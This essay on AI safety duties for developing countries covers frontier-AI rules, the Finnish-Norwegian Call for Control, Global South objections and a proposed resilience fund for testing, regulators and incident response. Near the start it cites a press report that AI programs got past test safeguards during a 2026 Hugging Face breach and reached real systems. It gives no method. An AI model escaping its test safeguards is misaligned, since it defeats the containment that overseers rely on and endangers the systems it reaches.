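# Developing countries, AI safety obligations and the case for a resilience fund

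## What AI safety obligations ask of states that do not build advanced AI

AI safety obligations are duties, set by a law, a treaty or an agreed standard, to test AI systems, report on them, supervise them or respond to their risks. Most current debate about these duties concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere.

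Governments have begun to discuss common safety standards for frontier AI. Many of the states that would be subject to them belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. These states generally host no frontier developer, though China, which describes itself as a developing country, is the obvious exception. Many of the others object to unfunded duties and to rules they had little part in writing. One proposal is a resilience fund, which would pay for testing, regulators and emergency response where governments cannot afford them.

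The fund is intended for exposed states, meaning states that can suffer harm from AI they do not build and that lack the means to test it, regulate it or respond when it fails. A state without a frontier developer is not necessarily exposed. Norway, for example, has none, but it has well-funded regulators and can hire specialists.

The missing means are independent evaluation, regulator capacity and incident response. Independent evaluation is the testing of an AI system by people who neither built it nor answer to its builder. Regulator capacity is the staff, legal powers, budget and technical skill that a public authority needs to apply its rules. Incident response is detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from harm caused by or through an AI system. A thief who uses a model to break into a tax office does harm through AI, but the AI system can also be the intruder. *Leaders push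 for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, as a case of AI programs getting past test safeguards and into real systems. Unlike a technology company, a land registry or provincial hospital may have no engineers watching its servers.

### Who owes what

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from discussing "obligations" without saying who would bear them. The heaviest technical duties in current proposals fall on developers, who would have to test a model before release and report serious incidents afterwards. No one else can do this work, because only the developer has the unreleased model and the full records of its behaviour.

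Organisations that use AI have more modest duties than those that build it. They must check that a system suits the task, keep a person in charge of it, and record and report failures. Banks and power companies are the usual examples, but a ministry that buys a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions is also a user, so some of these duties apply to the governments of exposed states before they have regulated anyone.

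States would also have duties of their own. A government would have to name an authority, enforce the rules, share incident reports with other governments, and perhaps help verify that companies and countries have done what they promised. The table shows what each duty would require of a government that hosts no frontier developer. Its entries are inferred from the duties; no agreed international text contains such a list.

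| Duty | Who bears it | Staff the government needs | Laboratory access | Legal powers | Response team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer | A few people able to read a test report critically | Through a trusted evaluator, probably abroad | To obtain results from a foreign seller | No |
| Reporting incidents to authorities | Developer | Officers who receive and sort reports | Now and then, to reproduce a fault | To require notice from firms with no local office | Yes |
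| Safe use of AI in services | Organisation that uses it | Inspectors who know the sector | For tests in local languages and conditions | To inspect, suspend and fine | Yes, for essential services |
| Naming an authority | State | A head, lawyers, some engineers | None | A statute or decree | No |
| Enforcing the rules | State | Investigators and litigators | For evidence | To issue orders and penalties | To preserve evidence |
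| Sharing incident reports with other states | State | A contact point on call at all hours | None | To exchange confidential information | Yes |
| Joining verification | State | Specialists who can question a developer's tests | Its own or a shared laboratory | To ratify an agreement and protect secrets | No |

Every obligation in the table requires government staff, even where the developer bears the duty. A test report is of little use to a government if nobody there can tell a rigorous test from a weak one. Naming an authority is by far the cheapest item, and a government could do it quickly by decree, but the resulting office would have no capacity to do the work.

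The need for expensive testing laboratories is easy to overstate. A given model is largely the same in Lagos and in London, so competent testers need to check only once whether it helps someone build a weapon, provided that others can see the results. The setting does vary, including the user's language, the payment system the model connects to, and whether a clinic has a second doctor to catch an error. Testing a model in these settings requires local knowledge more than it requires large amounts of computing power. Legal powers raise a different difficulty, because a developer that dislikes a small market's conditions can stop selling there.

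### What binds now

No global treaty governs frontier AI. Binding law exists mainly where developers are based or have large sales. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, wherever the company is based. The Act also requires each member state to name supervising authorities. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them to publish safety frameworks. Vietnam has an AI law although it has no frontier developer. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is a treaty that countries outside Europe may join, but it covers AI in general and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no capability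 thresholds or testing regime for frontier models.

An exposed state that has passed no AI law and joined no convention therefore has very few AI safety obligations today. Much of the objection from the Global South concerns rules that governments have yet to negotiate. The objection is still timely, because a government has more leverage over the terms of an agreement before it signs than after. But nobody can yet say what compliance would cost, because nobody knows what the text would require.

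The same state also receives very little from the laws in force. Incident reports under the AI Act go to European authorities. The European Commission may pass confidential information to regulators in other countries, but only where a confidentiality arrangement exists, and a country without a regulator has no body that can make one.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The best available guide to what a future agreement might contain is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal launched on 21 September 2026 by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations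 to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which extra precautions begin.

In the half-sentence that matters most to exposed states, the signatories call on governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Elsewhere they add that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. This is a real concession to states that cannot do their own testing, but it is very loose and specifies no sum, payer or date. Germany and Kenya could both sign it while expecting very different costs, because "access" could mean a copy of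 a test report written in London, a place for a Kenyan specialist in the laboratory that wrote it, or a laboratory in Nairobi.

Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, but a state with no frontier AI developer would have almost nothing for inspectors to examine. Such a state would want to see what inspectors found elsewhere, and to receive the kind of help the IAEA gives developing members through its technical cooperation programme. The Call has no equivalent of that programme.

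The Call also imposes no obligations. It does not create a UN agency, set thresholds or start a testing regime, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026); governments would have to negotiate all of that. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it was launched and repeated its proposal for an institution, Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

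Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch, 22 people in all. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21, and the list remained open. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the only African leaders on the launch list. Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed too, but no leader from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands did. So the Call has some support in the Global South, though little of it comes from the poorest states, which would find the duties in the table hardest to meet.

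The more damaging absences are among the larger powers. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post. Three days later, ChannelNews's *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) still listed France, Britain, the United States, China and India as outside the declaration, and suggested that some of them might prefer to lead their own initiative. Britain's prime minister, for example, wanted to develop safety standards through the G20 during the British presidency in 2027. Without the United States and China, the signatories have no direct authority over most frontier developers where those companies train their models. They can set conditions for selling in their own markets, which gives the European Union considerable power but Kenya little.

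Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a global framework reached by consensus, with a role for the UN. A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the UN's work on climate change. A framework convention usually settles principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, so even if countries agreed on one quickly, exposed states would still face years of bargaining over those duties.

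### Rival texts and the coming negotiations

The Call for Control competes with other texts that have different aims. The most similar to this Finnish-Norwegian initiative is France's Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to a public repository of evaluation material. The repository would be of some use to a regulator with three employees and would cost it nothing. The signatories also see a role for an existing network of evaluation bodies in making methods and results accessible to countries in different regions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control. The Paris Call added companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft,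 Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. The official versions also differ in substance. The one on the Élysée's page, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification in its list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian one does not.

Shortly before the launch of the Call for Control, the United States won G20 backing for its Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that favour sector-by-sector rules and advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. The US commerce secretary said all G20 members endorsed them at a ministerial meeting, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, all G20 members, also signed the Call for Control. A country can follow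 both texts by giving AI duties to its existing bank, health and telecoms regulators, which is easier if those regulators already employ engineers.

A third text is a draft resolution on AI governance from the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The committee approved it on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), reported 47 abstentions, while CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), reported 42. Russia proposed the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. It excludes military uses, and its sponsors call for wider access to AI for developing countries and warn against a monopoly by a few companies and states. General Assembly resolutions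 of this kind do not bind governments. The vote shows that a text centred on access and development can attract far more states than the Call for Control had at its launch, although voting for a resolution commits a government to less than promising to test and report does.

G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles in Florida in December 2026. The General Assembly will take up the Second Committee's draft in plenary the same month, according to CNews. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will meet on 3 and 4 May 2027 for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that a General Assembly resolution established in August 2025. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, The Korea Times reported in *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), so a small Caribbean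 state will help shape the agenda.

The next of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 takes place in Geneva in June 2027. In Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That deadline would give governments about five months after the Geneva summit to finish the framework.

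## The case against obligations without money or a say

Governments in the Global South have objected to an AI safety treaty before one has been drafted. They complain that a small group of countries would write obligations for every country, and that the states least able to meet these obligations would have to find the money themselves. Few of them oppose safety rules as such.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in shaping. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the same session. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, a Reuters report, also quotes Belize's prime minister,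 John Briceño, who thought good governance of AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services, but warned that poor governance could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere.

A new agreement might require a telecoms regulator with a dozen engineers to answer incident reports at any hour and judge tests of a model it has never been able to examine. Engineers assigned to this would have to drop other work, perhaps tracing mobile-money fraud. The tests would be about biological weapons, even though the letters the regulator receives are about a lending app. Nobody from the country would have helped choose the tests, and the company that sells the model would book its profits abroad.

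The case is strong, but it contains four complaints that need different remedies. The first is that the duty uses up scarce money and staff. The second is that the state could not comply even if it wanted to. The third is that others wrote the standard, and the fourth is that the standard deals with risks that are not the country's most pressing.

### Cost and ability

Cost is the easiest complaint to understand but the least documented publicly. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, came close to making it in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", but the finance it requested was for AI infrastructure, through a proposed Global Fund on AI, and it did not estimate the cost of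 compliance. South Africa's minister Solly Malatsi was similarly general during his country's G20 presidency in 2025. According to The Citizen's *Malatsi calls for ethical use of AI*, he said practical action, capacity building and "resource mobilisation" had to accompany global dialogue. Wanting a data centre is different from wanting help with an incident desk, and negotiators who treat these as one request will probably overestimate how much of the demand a safety fund could satisfy.

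A poor state does not necessarily save money by staying out of a common standard, because going without common rules is expensive too. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic, unofficial transcript of the Geneva session on safety, records a warning from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies. He said that fragmented rules raise compliance burdens for small companies and for developers from low-income countries, who may lack the resources to follow several regimes at once. He added that weaker states may have to choose between adopting dominant frameworks that do not fit them and losing trade, investment and data flows.

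Pakistan made the complaint about ability best. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," its delegate said in the same session. *AI systems must be developed, used in full compliance with international law*, a report by Pakistan's state news agency, APP, identifies the speaker as the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja. She argued that the means of testing AI remain in the countries that build it, so developing countries have to accept safety assurances they cannot check. She wanted governments to treat the capacity to evaluate AI as part of safety, and to support it with shared tools and pooled expertise. The complaint about ability seems to be the least contested of the four. The Dialogue's co-chairs listed the need to build "capacity, not access alone" among the points of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

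In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo argues that safety frameworks tend to assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers and a press that can expose failures. Where those institutions are weak, a company can publish an honest transparency report and no one will act on it. Orembo works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

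Speaking in Geneva, Leonardo Cervera Navas, of the authority that supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, praised civil aviation because the same safety rules apply in Kabul and in New York. The rules are the same on paper, but the EU has for years banned every Afghan airline from its airspace because it does not trust the Afghan authorities to supervise them.

### Authorship

More speakers complained about who writes the rules than about anything else. Pakistan warned against a system in which "the rules of a few become binding on the many". Bangladesh's delegate objected to standards "developed by a few and applied to many", and Brazil's delegate wanted developing countries to help shape the rules as full participants. According to the account that Pakistan's Ministry of IT and Telecommunication (2026) gave of its minister's plenary speech a day earlier, inclusion means "having a voice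 in writing the rules".

Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the safety session, described how countries are excluded. She said institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also had roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said. Those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they test. This argument is better than most on the subject because it does not assume bad faith. She also cited a preliminary scientific assessment that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

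South Africa's position is less clear. Orembo reports that a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. In the United Nations transcript, which seems to skip part of the speech, the delegate asks for better coordinated and more inclusive governance. The delegate also credits the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and the EU's AI Act with helping to establish a shared baseline. The transcribed remarks are much milder than Pakistan's.

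Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body, so its participants do not pass rules. Defenders of the present arrangements can still point to its broad participation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) records that delegations from 163 countries attended, and the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Guterres said at the opening that every country had a seat at the table for the first time.

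In the Hiroshima process, as is more usual, Japan and its G7 partners developed the principles first and other countries endorsed them afterwards. By the Japanese delegate's count, about 70 countries and regions have done so, some of them in the Global South. Visa problems can also keep invited speakers from attending meetings in Geneva. A researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI could not get her visa in time, said the colleague who spoke in her place.

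Even so, authorship is a better reason to question a standard than to reject it. A sound test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is sound whoever wrote it. It matters much more who chooses what to test.

### Relevance: model risks and deployment risks

Orembo gives the most careful account of that choice. She separates model risks, which come from an AI system's capabilities, from deployment risks, which come from how the system interacts with the institution using it and the society around it. Model risks include deceiving people, helping with a biological attack and running a cyber operation. Her examples of deployment risks are far more ordinary. A credit-scoring system quietly excludes informal workers from finance. Citizens cannot meaningfully refuse a digital identity programme, or cannot appeal when an automated welfare system turns them down. A medical translation model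 fails in a language nobody tested it in.

A model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still do harm when it is used in a different setting. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machines had mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". She calls frontier risks legitimate, but she objects that the safety agenda measures them and leaves out the others, partly because so few countries of the Global South belong to the network of AI safety institutes, which evaluate frontier models. Kenya is one of the few that do.

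The South Centre went further, calling AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. *UN Global Dialogue on AI will write the rules*, a 2026 opinion article from SABC News, helps explain why, reporting that only 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 68% of people worldwide. A government with so few people online could reasonably prioritise building power lines over testing AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

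Orembo's distinction is weaker than it first seems for credit scoring, identity and welfare systems. These systems need not involve frontier AI, and a frontier standard that ignores them does not make them worse. The standard does harm only if it diverts people who would otherwise have worked on those systems, and the objection is then to the resources that compliance requires. Model risks are also not necessarily remote, since an attacker can use a model built in California against a hospital in Zambia.

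Medical translation is the stronger example, because people use general-purpose models to translate. A standard that tested those models only in major languages would give a rural clinic in Ethiopia false assurance. Some rich countries have the same problem. Latvia's delegate complained in Geneva that leading models were falling further behind in less common languages, and that using AI in them takes several times as many tokens, the units of text by which companies usually charge. Exposed states that want multilingual testing may find allies in Europe.

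### The fairness argument

Many critics also argue, on grounds of justice, that those who create the risk from AI should pay for protection, because a few states and firms create that risk and take most of the gain while others bear part of the harm. Pria Chetty, executive director of Research ICT Africa, said in Geneva that current approaches to AI governance extract value "without reciprocal benefit, input, or control", according to Research ICT Africa's *Embedding justice from Geneva to South Africa the Sahel and onwards* (2026).

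Civil society groups were angrier. The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations and the Global South Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The two coalitions published their case three days before the Dialogue opened, in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They wrote that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply devalued labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They want an end to this "extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer data governance and investment in public computing power. They also want governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI, a principle from climate diplomacy under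 which all states share a duty, but those with more responsibility for the problem and more means to deal with it should do more.

The claim that a few actors create the risk is strong for model risks, as the Costa Rican minister's figures suggest, though a count of models shows where they come from, not how dangerous they are. The claim is much weaker for deployment risks, because the bank that installs a scoring system is often local, as is the ministry that runs a welfare scheme without appeals. Orembo's distinction therefore supports the complaint about relevance but weakens the fairness argument. The more a country's AI harms come from deployment, the less of the cost it can fairly ask developers in California to cover. If a foreign company sells a translation tool without checking how well it handles the local language, both the company and the ministry that bought the tool owe something.

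The gains from AI are lopsided if measured by investment. Hundreds of billions of dollars of private money go into AI while many developing countries receive "just a trickle", Guterres said in remarks that Inter Press Service reported in July. But users also gain, often in ways that company accounts do not capture. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that, if conditions are right, AI could add about 4% to the economy of Sub-Saharan Africa within ten years. These benefits weaken the complaint about lopsided gains but do not defeat it, because people who benefit from AI can still object to the harm it does them. A third of humanity is also offline, by Guterres's figure, and people who have never used a chatbot gain little from AI directly but still suffer if an AI-assisted attack shuts their clinic.

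Hardly anyone disputes that others bear part of the harm, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. According to Orembo, the UN panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of structural vulnerabilities, limited infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. Anyone seeking payment for the harm would need a figure, which this finding does not provide.

The claim that whoever causes harm should pay for protection needs the most support. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, look for that support in human rights law. They argue that closing the AI divide is a duty of cooperation under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, not charity. They propose judging arrangements by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in standards and whether poorer countries gain capacity.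 A weakness of this approach is that the United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it.

A problem with the climate comparison is that AI risk has no unit like the tonnes of carbon dioxide that climate negotiators can count. Governments would also have to decide whether China pays as a creator of risk or receives money as a developing country, and whether states or companies should pay. The fairness argument gives a good reason for someone other than Belize to pay, but it doesn't establish who should pay or how much.

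### What money could answer

Funding resolves the complaint about cost almost by definition. A donor would have to cover the incremental cost, which is what a country spends to meet an international obligation beyond what it would have spent anyway.

Ability is slower and harder to buy. Grants can equip a regional laboratory and pay evaluators enough to keep them from leaving for London, but they cannot make a developer give those evaluators access to its model. Orembo notes that even the established safety institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with the companies for access.

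Money helps only a little with authorship. A fund could usefully pay for flights and for specialists to sit on standards committees, but it could not give those specialists an equal say. It could even make matters worse if the donors' consultants ended up drafting the recipient's law. Money has similar limits for relevance. A grant could pay Kenyan researchers to test medical translation in Swahili and Luo, but the body that sets the standard would still have to agree to use their results, which donors may find harder to concede than money.

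In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report from the youth group Encode, Podar, Baffour and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why countries of the Global South might be missing from AI safety summits. The countries may not have been invited, they may have lacked the capacity to contribute, or the agenda may not have reflected their concerns. Of these problems, only the lack of capacity can be remedied mainly with money.

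### Refusing, not complying and asking for better terms

So far, the states raising these objections have almost always asked for better terms while intending to join, rather than refusing to sign an agreement or signing it and not complying. Calling all three resistance to AI safety rules would blur the differences between them.

Outright refusals are hard to find, partly because there are few obligations to refuse. Most leaders from the Global South were absent from the Call for Control at its launch, but so were the leaders of Britain and Japan, and a missing signature can mean anything from hostility to administrative delay. In Geneva, Bangladesh asked for "binding legal obligations" and demanded an equal voice in the same speech. *Tanzania calls for stronger global cooperation on AI governance* (2026), in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, reports that the country called for stronger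 cooperation under inclusive and equitable frameworks. Costa Rica wants shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods before the 2027 Dialogue, and it would let countries phase in the rules as their institutions allow.

There are no global obligations on frontier AI yet, so nobody can observe whether countries would sign them and then fail to comply. Podar and colleagues expect poor compliance if agreements exclude the Global South and look neo-colonial. They cite the Global Compact for Migration, which several governments abandoned in 2017 and 2018. This is a poor example because those governments included the United States, Australia and Hungary, none of which had lacked a say. Climate and ozone agreements, which came with funds, offer better evidence.

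A government that doesn't get what it wants in the UN talks can turn to other forums. Nine days after its minister spoke in the Geneva safety session, Pakistan signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Nukta's *Pakistan backs inclusive global AI governance at Shanghai conference* (2026). Later that month, *Shifting geopolitics of tech* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, urged the government to use its membership to seek AI rules that reflect the needs of emerging economies. Pakistan can do that and stay in the UN talks, so this is not a refusal either. But membership improves Pakistan's bargaining position, and negotiators in Helsinki and Brussels would be unwise to assume that it will sign whatever they send.

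## The case for a resilience fund, and how one would work

A resilience fund could answer the objections about cost and ability by pooling outside money to pay for the staff, tests and emergency help that exposed states would need. The basic argument for one is that a safety agreement depends on the offices that carry it out, so a signature from a country without such an office adds very little to anyone's safety.

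Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, made this argument at a discussion of AI governance during the 2026 UN General Assembly. He said that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". The Rwandan news site KT Press reports that he described a conversation taking place in two rooms, one where AI companies discuss safety with each other and another where rival governments negotiate. The countries outside both rooms will still use the models and be affected when they fail.

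Richer countries also have a selfish reason to pay. A UN scientific panel noted, according to KT Press, that no single company or country is likely to see enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Criminals may try an AI-assisted fraud on mobile-money users in Malawi before trying it on bank customers in Canada, and a Malawian team that recognised and reported the method would give the Canadians an early warning. This argument is strong for incident response but much weaker for local-language testing. A medical chatbot that fails in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, is no threat to Canada, so the case for donors funding such tests rests mainly on fairness.

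### Who has proposed one

No resilience fund for AI seems to be operating yet, though there are many plans for better AI institutions. In *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, Karoum (2026) proposes a seven-step plan for governing frontier AI, on the premise that the technology is developing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The parts of the fund described below come from other proposals.

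In January 2025, Encode Justice (2025), the youth group behind Podar and colleagues' report, recommended AI safety institutes in the Global South, joint emergency response and fellowships. These cover much of what a resilience fund would pay for. The group also wanted stress tests for language and cultural bias to begin within three months.

Political interest has grown since then. During the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Two months later, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown summit, where participants asked for stronger institutions to deal with AI risks, especially in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also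 wanted more investment in capacity and regional pools of the processors that run AI. But Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* points out that the hosts' closing declaration contains no firm financial commitments.

Guterres has proposed a UN fund for AI capacity that would, among other things, help countries test AI safety in local conditions, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. His successor would have to find the donors, because he leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Raising the money is much harder than announcing a fund. African leaders announced a $60 billion fund for AI development in April 2025, but nine months later it remained largely on paper, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance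 Reality* (2026).

### Paying for independent evaluation

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants to buy a chatbot that helps nurses in rural clinics judge how urgently a patient needs a doctor. A company in Blantyre built it on an American frontier model, and it answers in Chichewa. Before signing a contract, the ministry wants to know whether the chatbot is safe, but nobody on its staff can assess that.

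A well-equipped institute abroad should test for weapons risks, and Malawi would gain nothing by repeating those tests. The fund would pay a few specialists at a regional centre to read the institute's report critically and occasionally join its tests. But the centre would have to do its own testing, with Malawian nurses and linguists, to find out whether the chatbot understands a mother who describes her child's convulsions in Chichewa.

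The two jobs also require different access to the model. For the Chichewa tests, the centre could mostly use the same paid connection as any business customer. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias puts the cost of such access to closed models at up to thousands of dollars, which a fund could easily afford. Tests of dangerous abilities usually need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, because otherwise the testers mostly measure how often it refuses. Developers grant that access to very few institutes. A centre acting for many governments would have a better chance of getting it than Malawi alone, but a developer could still say no.

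Adapting safety tests to other languages is slow. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted a standard English-language test for bias. The test covers race, religion and gender, among other things, but not caste. To build a multilingual version, the evaluators checked the question templates by hand and removed, changed or added some. They then asked people to judge whether the templates suited India, translated them into seven Indian languages, had human translators verify the results and devised new measures. Only then could they begin the experiments, in which another language model helped to mark the answers. Dias says such work can take several months or more, so Encode Justice's three-month deadline looks optimistic.

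Automatic marking may also work badly for smaller languages. A model that understands Chichewa poorly will mark Chichewa answers poorly, so people would have to mark a good share of them. According to UA.News, Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in Bridgetown that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

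No centre could cover all of Africa's languages, which number between 1,500 and 3,000 by the estimates Dias cites, so it would have to choose by the number of speakers and by what could go wrong. Many languages cross borders, which is one of the better arguments for regional centres. People speak Chichewa in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique, for example, so one set of medical questions could serve three health ministries.

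The centre would then have to decide who sees the results. A sensible rule would give the developer a short period to correct errors and fix faults, but no veto over publication. The ministry and every regulator that shares the centre would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary without details that could help an attacker. Regulators could compare reports from different centres only if the centres used common terms. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the UN panel and regulators together develop a global evaluation framework with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements.

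### Paying for regulators

The report on the chatbot is useful only if someone in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, can act on it, and that person may not work for an AI regulator. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) include judges, auditors, parliamentarians and procurement officials among those who need training. Procurement officials belong on that list because in many poor countries the first official to make a real decision about an AI system will be the one who buys it.

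The fund's most useful spending here would probably be on salaries. Donors often prefer workshops because they end on a known date and produce a list of participants. But if an engineer returns from a workshop to a ministry that has no post for her, she will soon leave for a job elsewhere, such as at a bank. The fund could pay for a few posts for, say, five years, with the government covering a larger share each year. If the government never takes over the full cost, the office will close when the grant ends, and by then the country may have signed an agreement that depends on the office.

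Legal powers cost less but take longer to obtain. The fund can pay lawyers to draft a statute, but parliament must pass it, and a law written by foreign consultants would revive the complaint about authorship. Contracts are quicker for systems that the state buys. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to make the power to switch off an AI system a condition of purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung. Malawi's health ministry could write that into its contract next month, along with a right to test the chatbot and to be told about changes in the underlying model. The regulator would still need a law to cover a private lender's scoring system.

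Very small states will never employ a full set of specialists, and they don't need to, because they can share them. Five Eastern Caribbean countries already share a telecommunications authority, ECTEL, which gives technical advice to a small national commission in each country. A similar body for AI regulation could employ two lawyers, a statistician and several engineers to work for ten regulators in turn. Each government would still make its own decisions.

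A poorer country also has little reason to start its national AI institute with a new headquarters, since Germany is starting without one. Germany's institute will begin as a virtual institution that draws on staff at the country's information security office and network regulator, according to LawAI, a research organisation. A spokesperson for the German digital ministry said in August 2026 that the institute's core was already working.

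### Paying for incident response

Suppose Malawi buys the chatbot, and one Friday evening the American developer updates the underlying model. The chatbot starts rating some emergencies as minor, and a nurse notices that it has told her to send home a child who clearly needs a hospital.

The fund would pay for a national contact point where clinic staff could report an incident at any hour. Its officers would warn other clinics and call the supplier, the developer and their counterparts abroad. Their personal contacts matter more than the telephone line. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that direct channels between technical experts were important in the response to WannaCry, the ransomware attack that hit Britain's health service and many other organisations in 2017. Such channels can work outside the constraints of national politics and ordinary diplomacy. Officers would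 have to build these contacts through joint exercises before an incident, because a developer's security team may do little for a stranger who calls out of hours.

Ideally, the developer would contact Malawi first. If it discovers the fault itself or hears of it from a hospital in Peru, it should tell Malawi within hours. A law, a treaty or a contract has to require this notice, since money cannot secure it. The fund could help by negotiating one standard notification agreement for all the states it supports. A developer would find one agreement easier to handle than forty separate requests, and would find it harder to ignore forty governments acting together.

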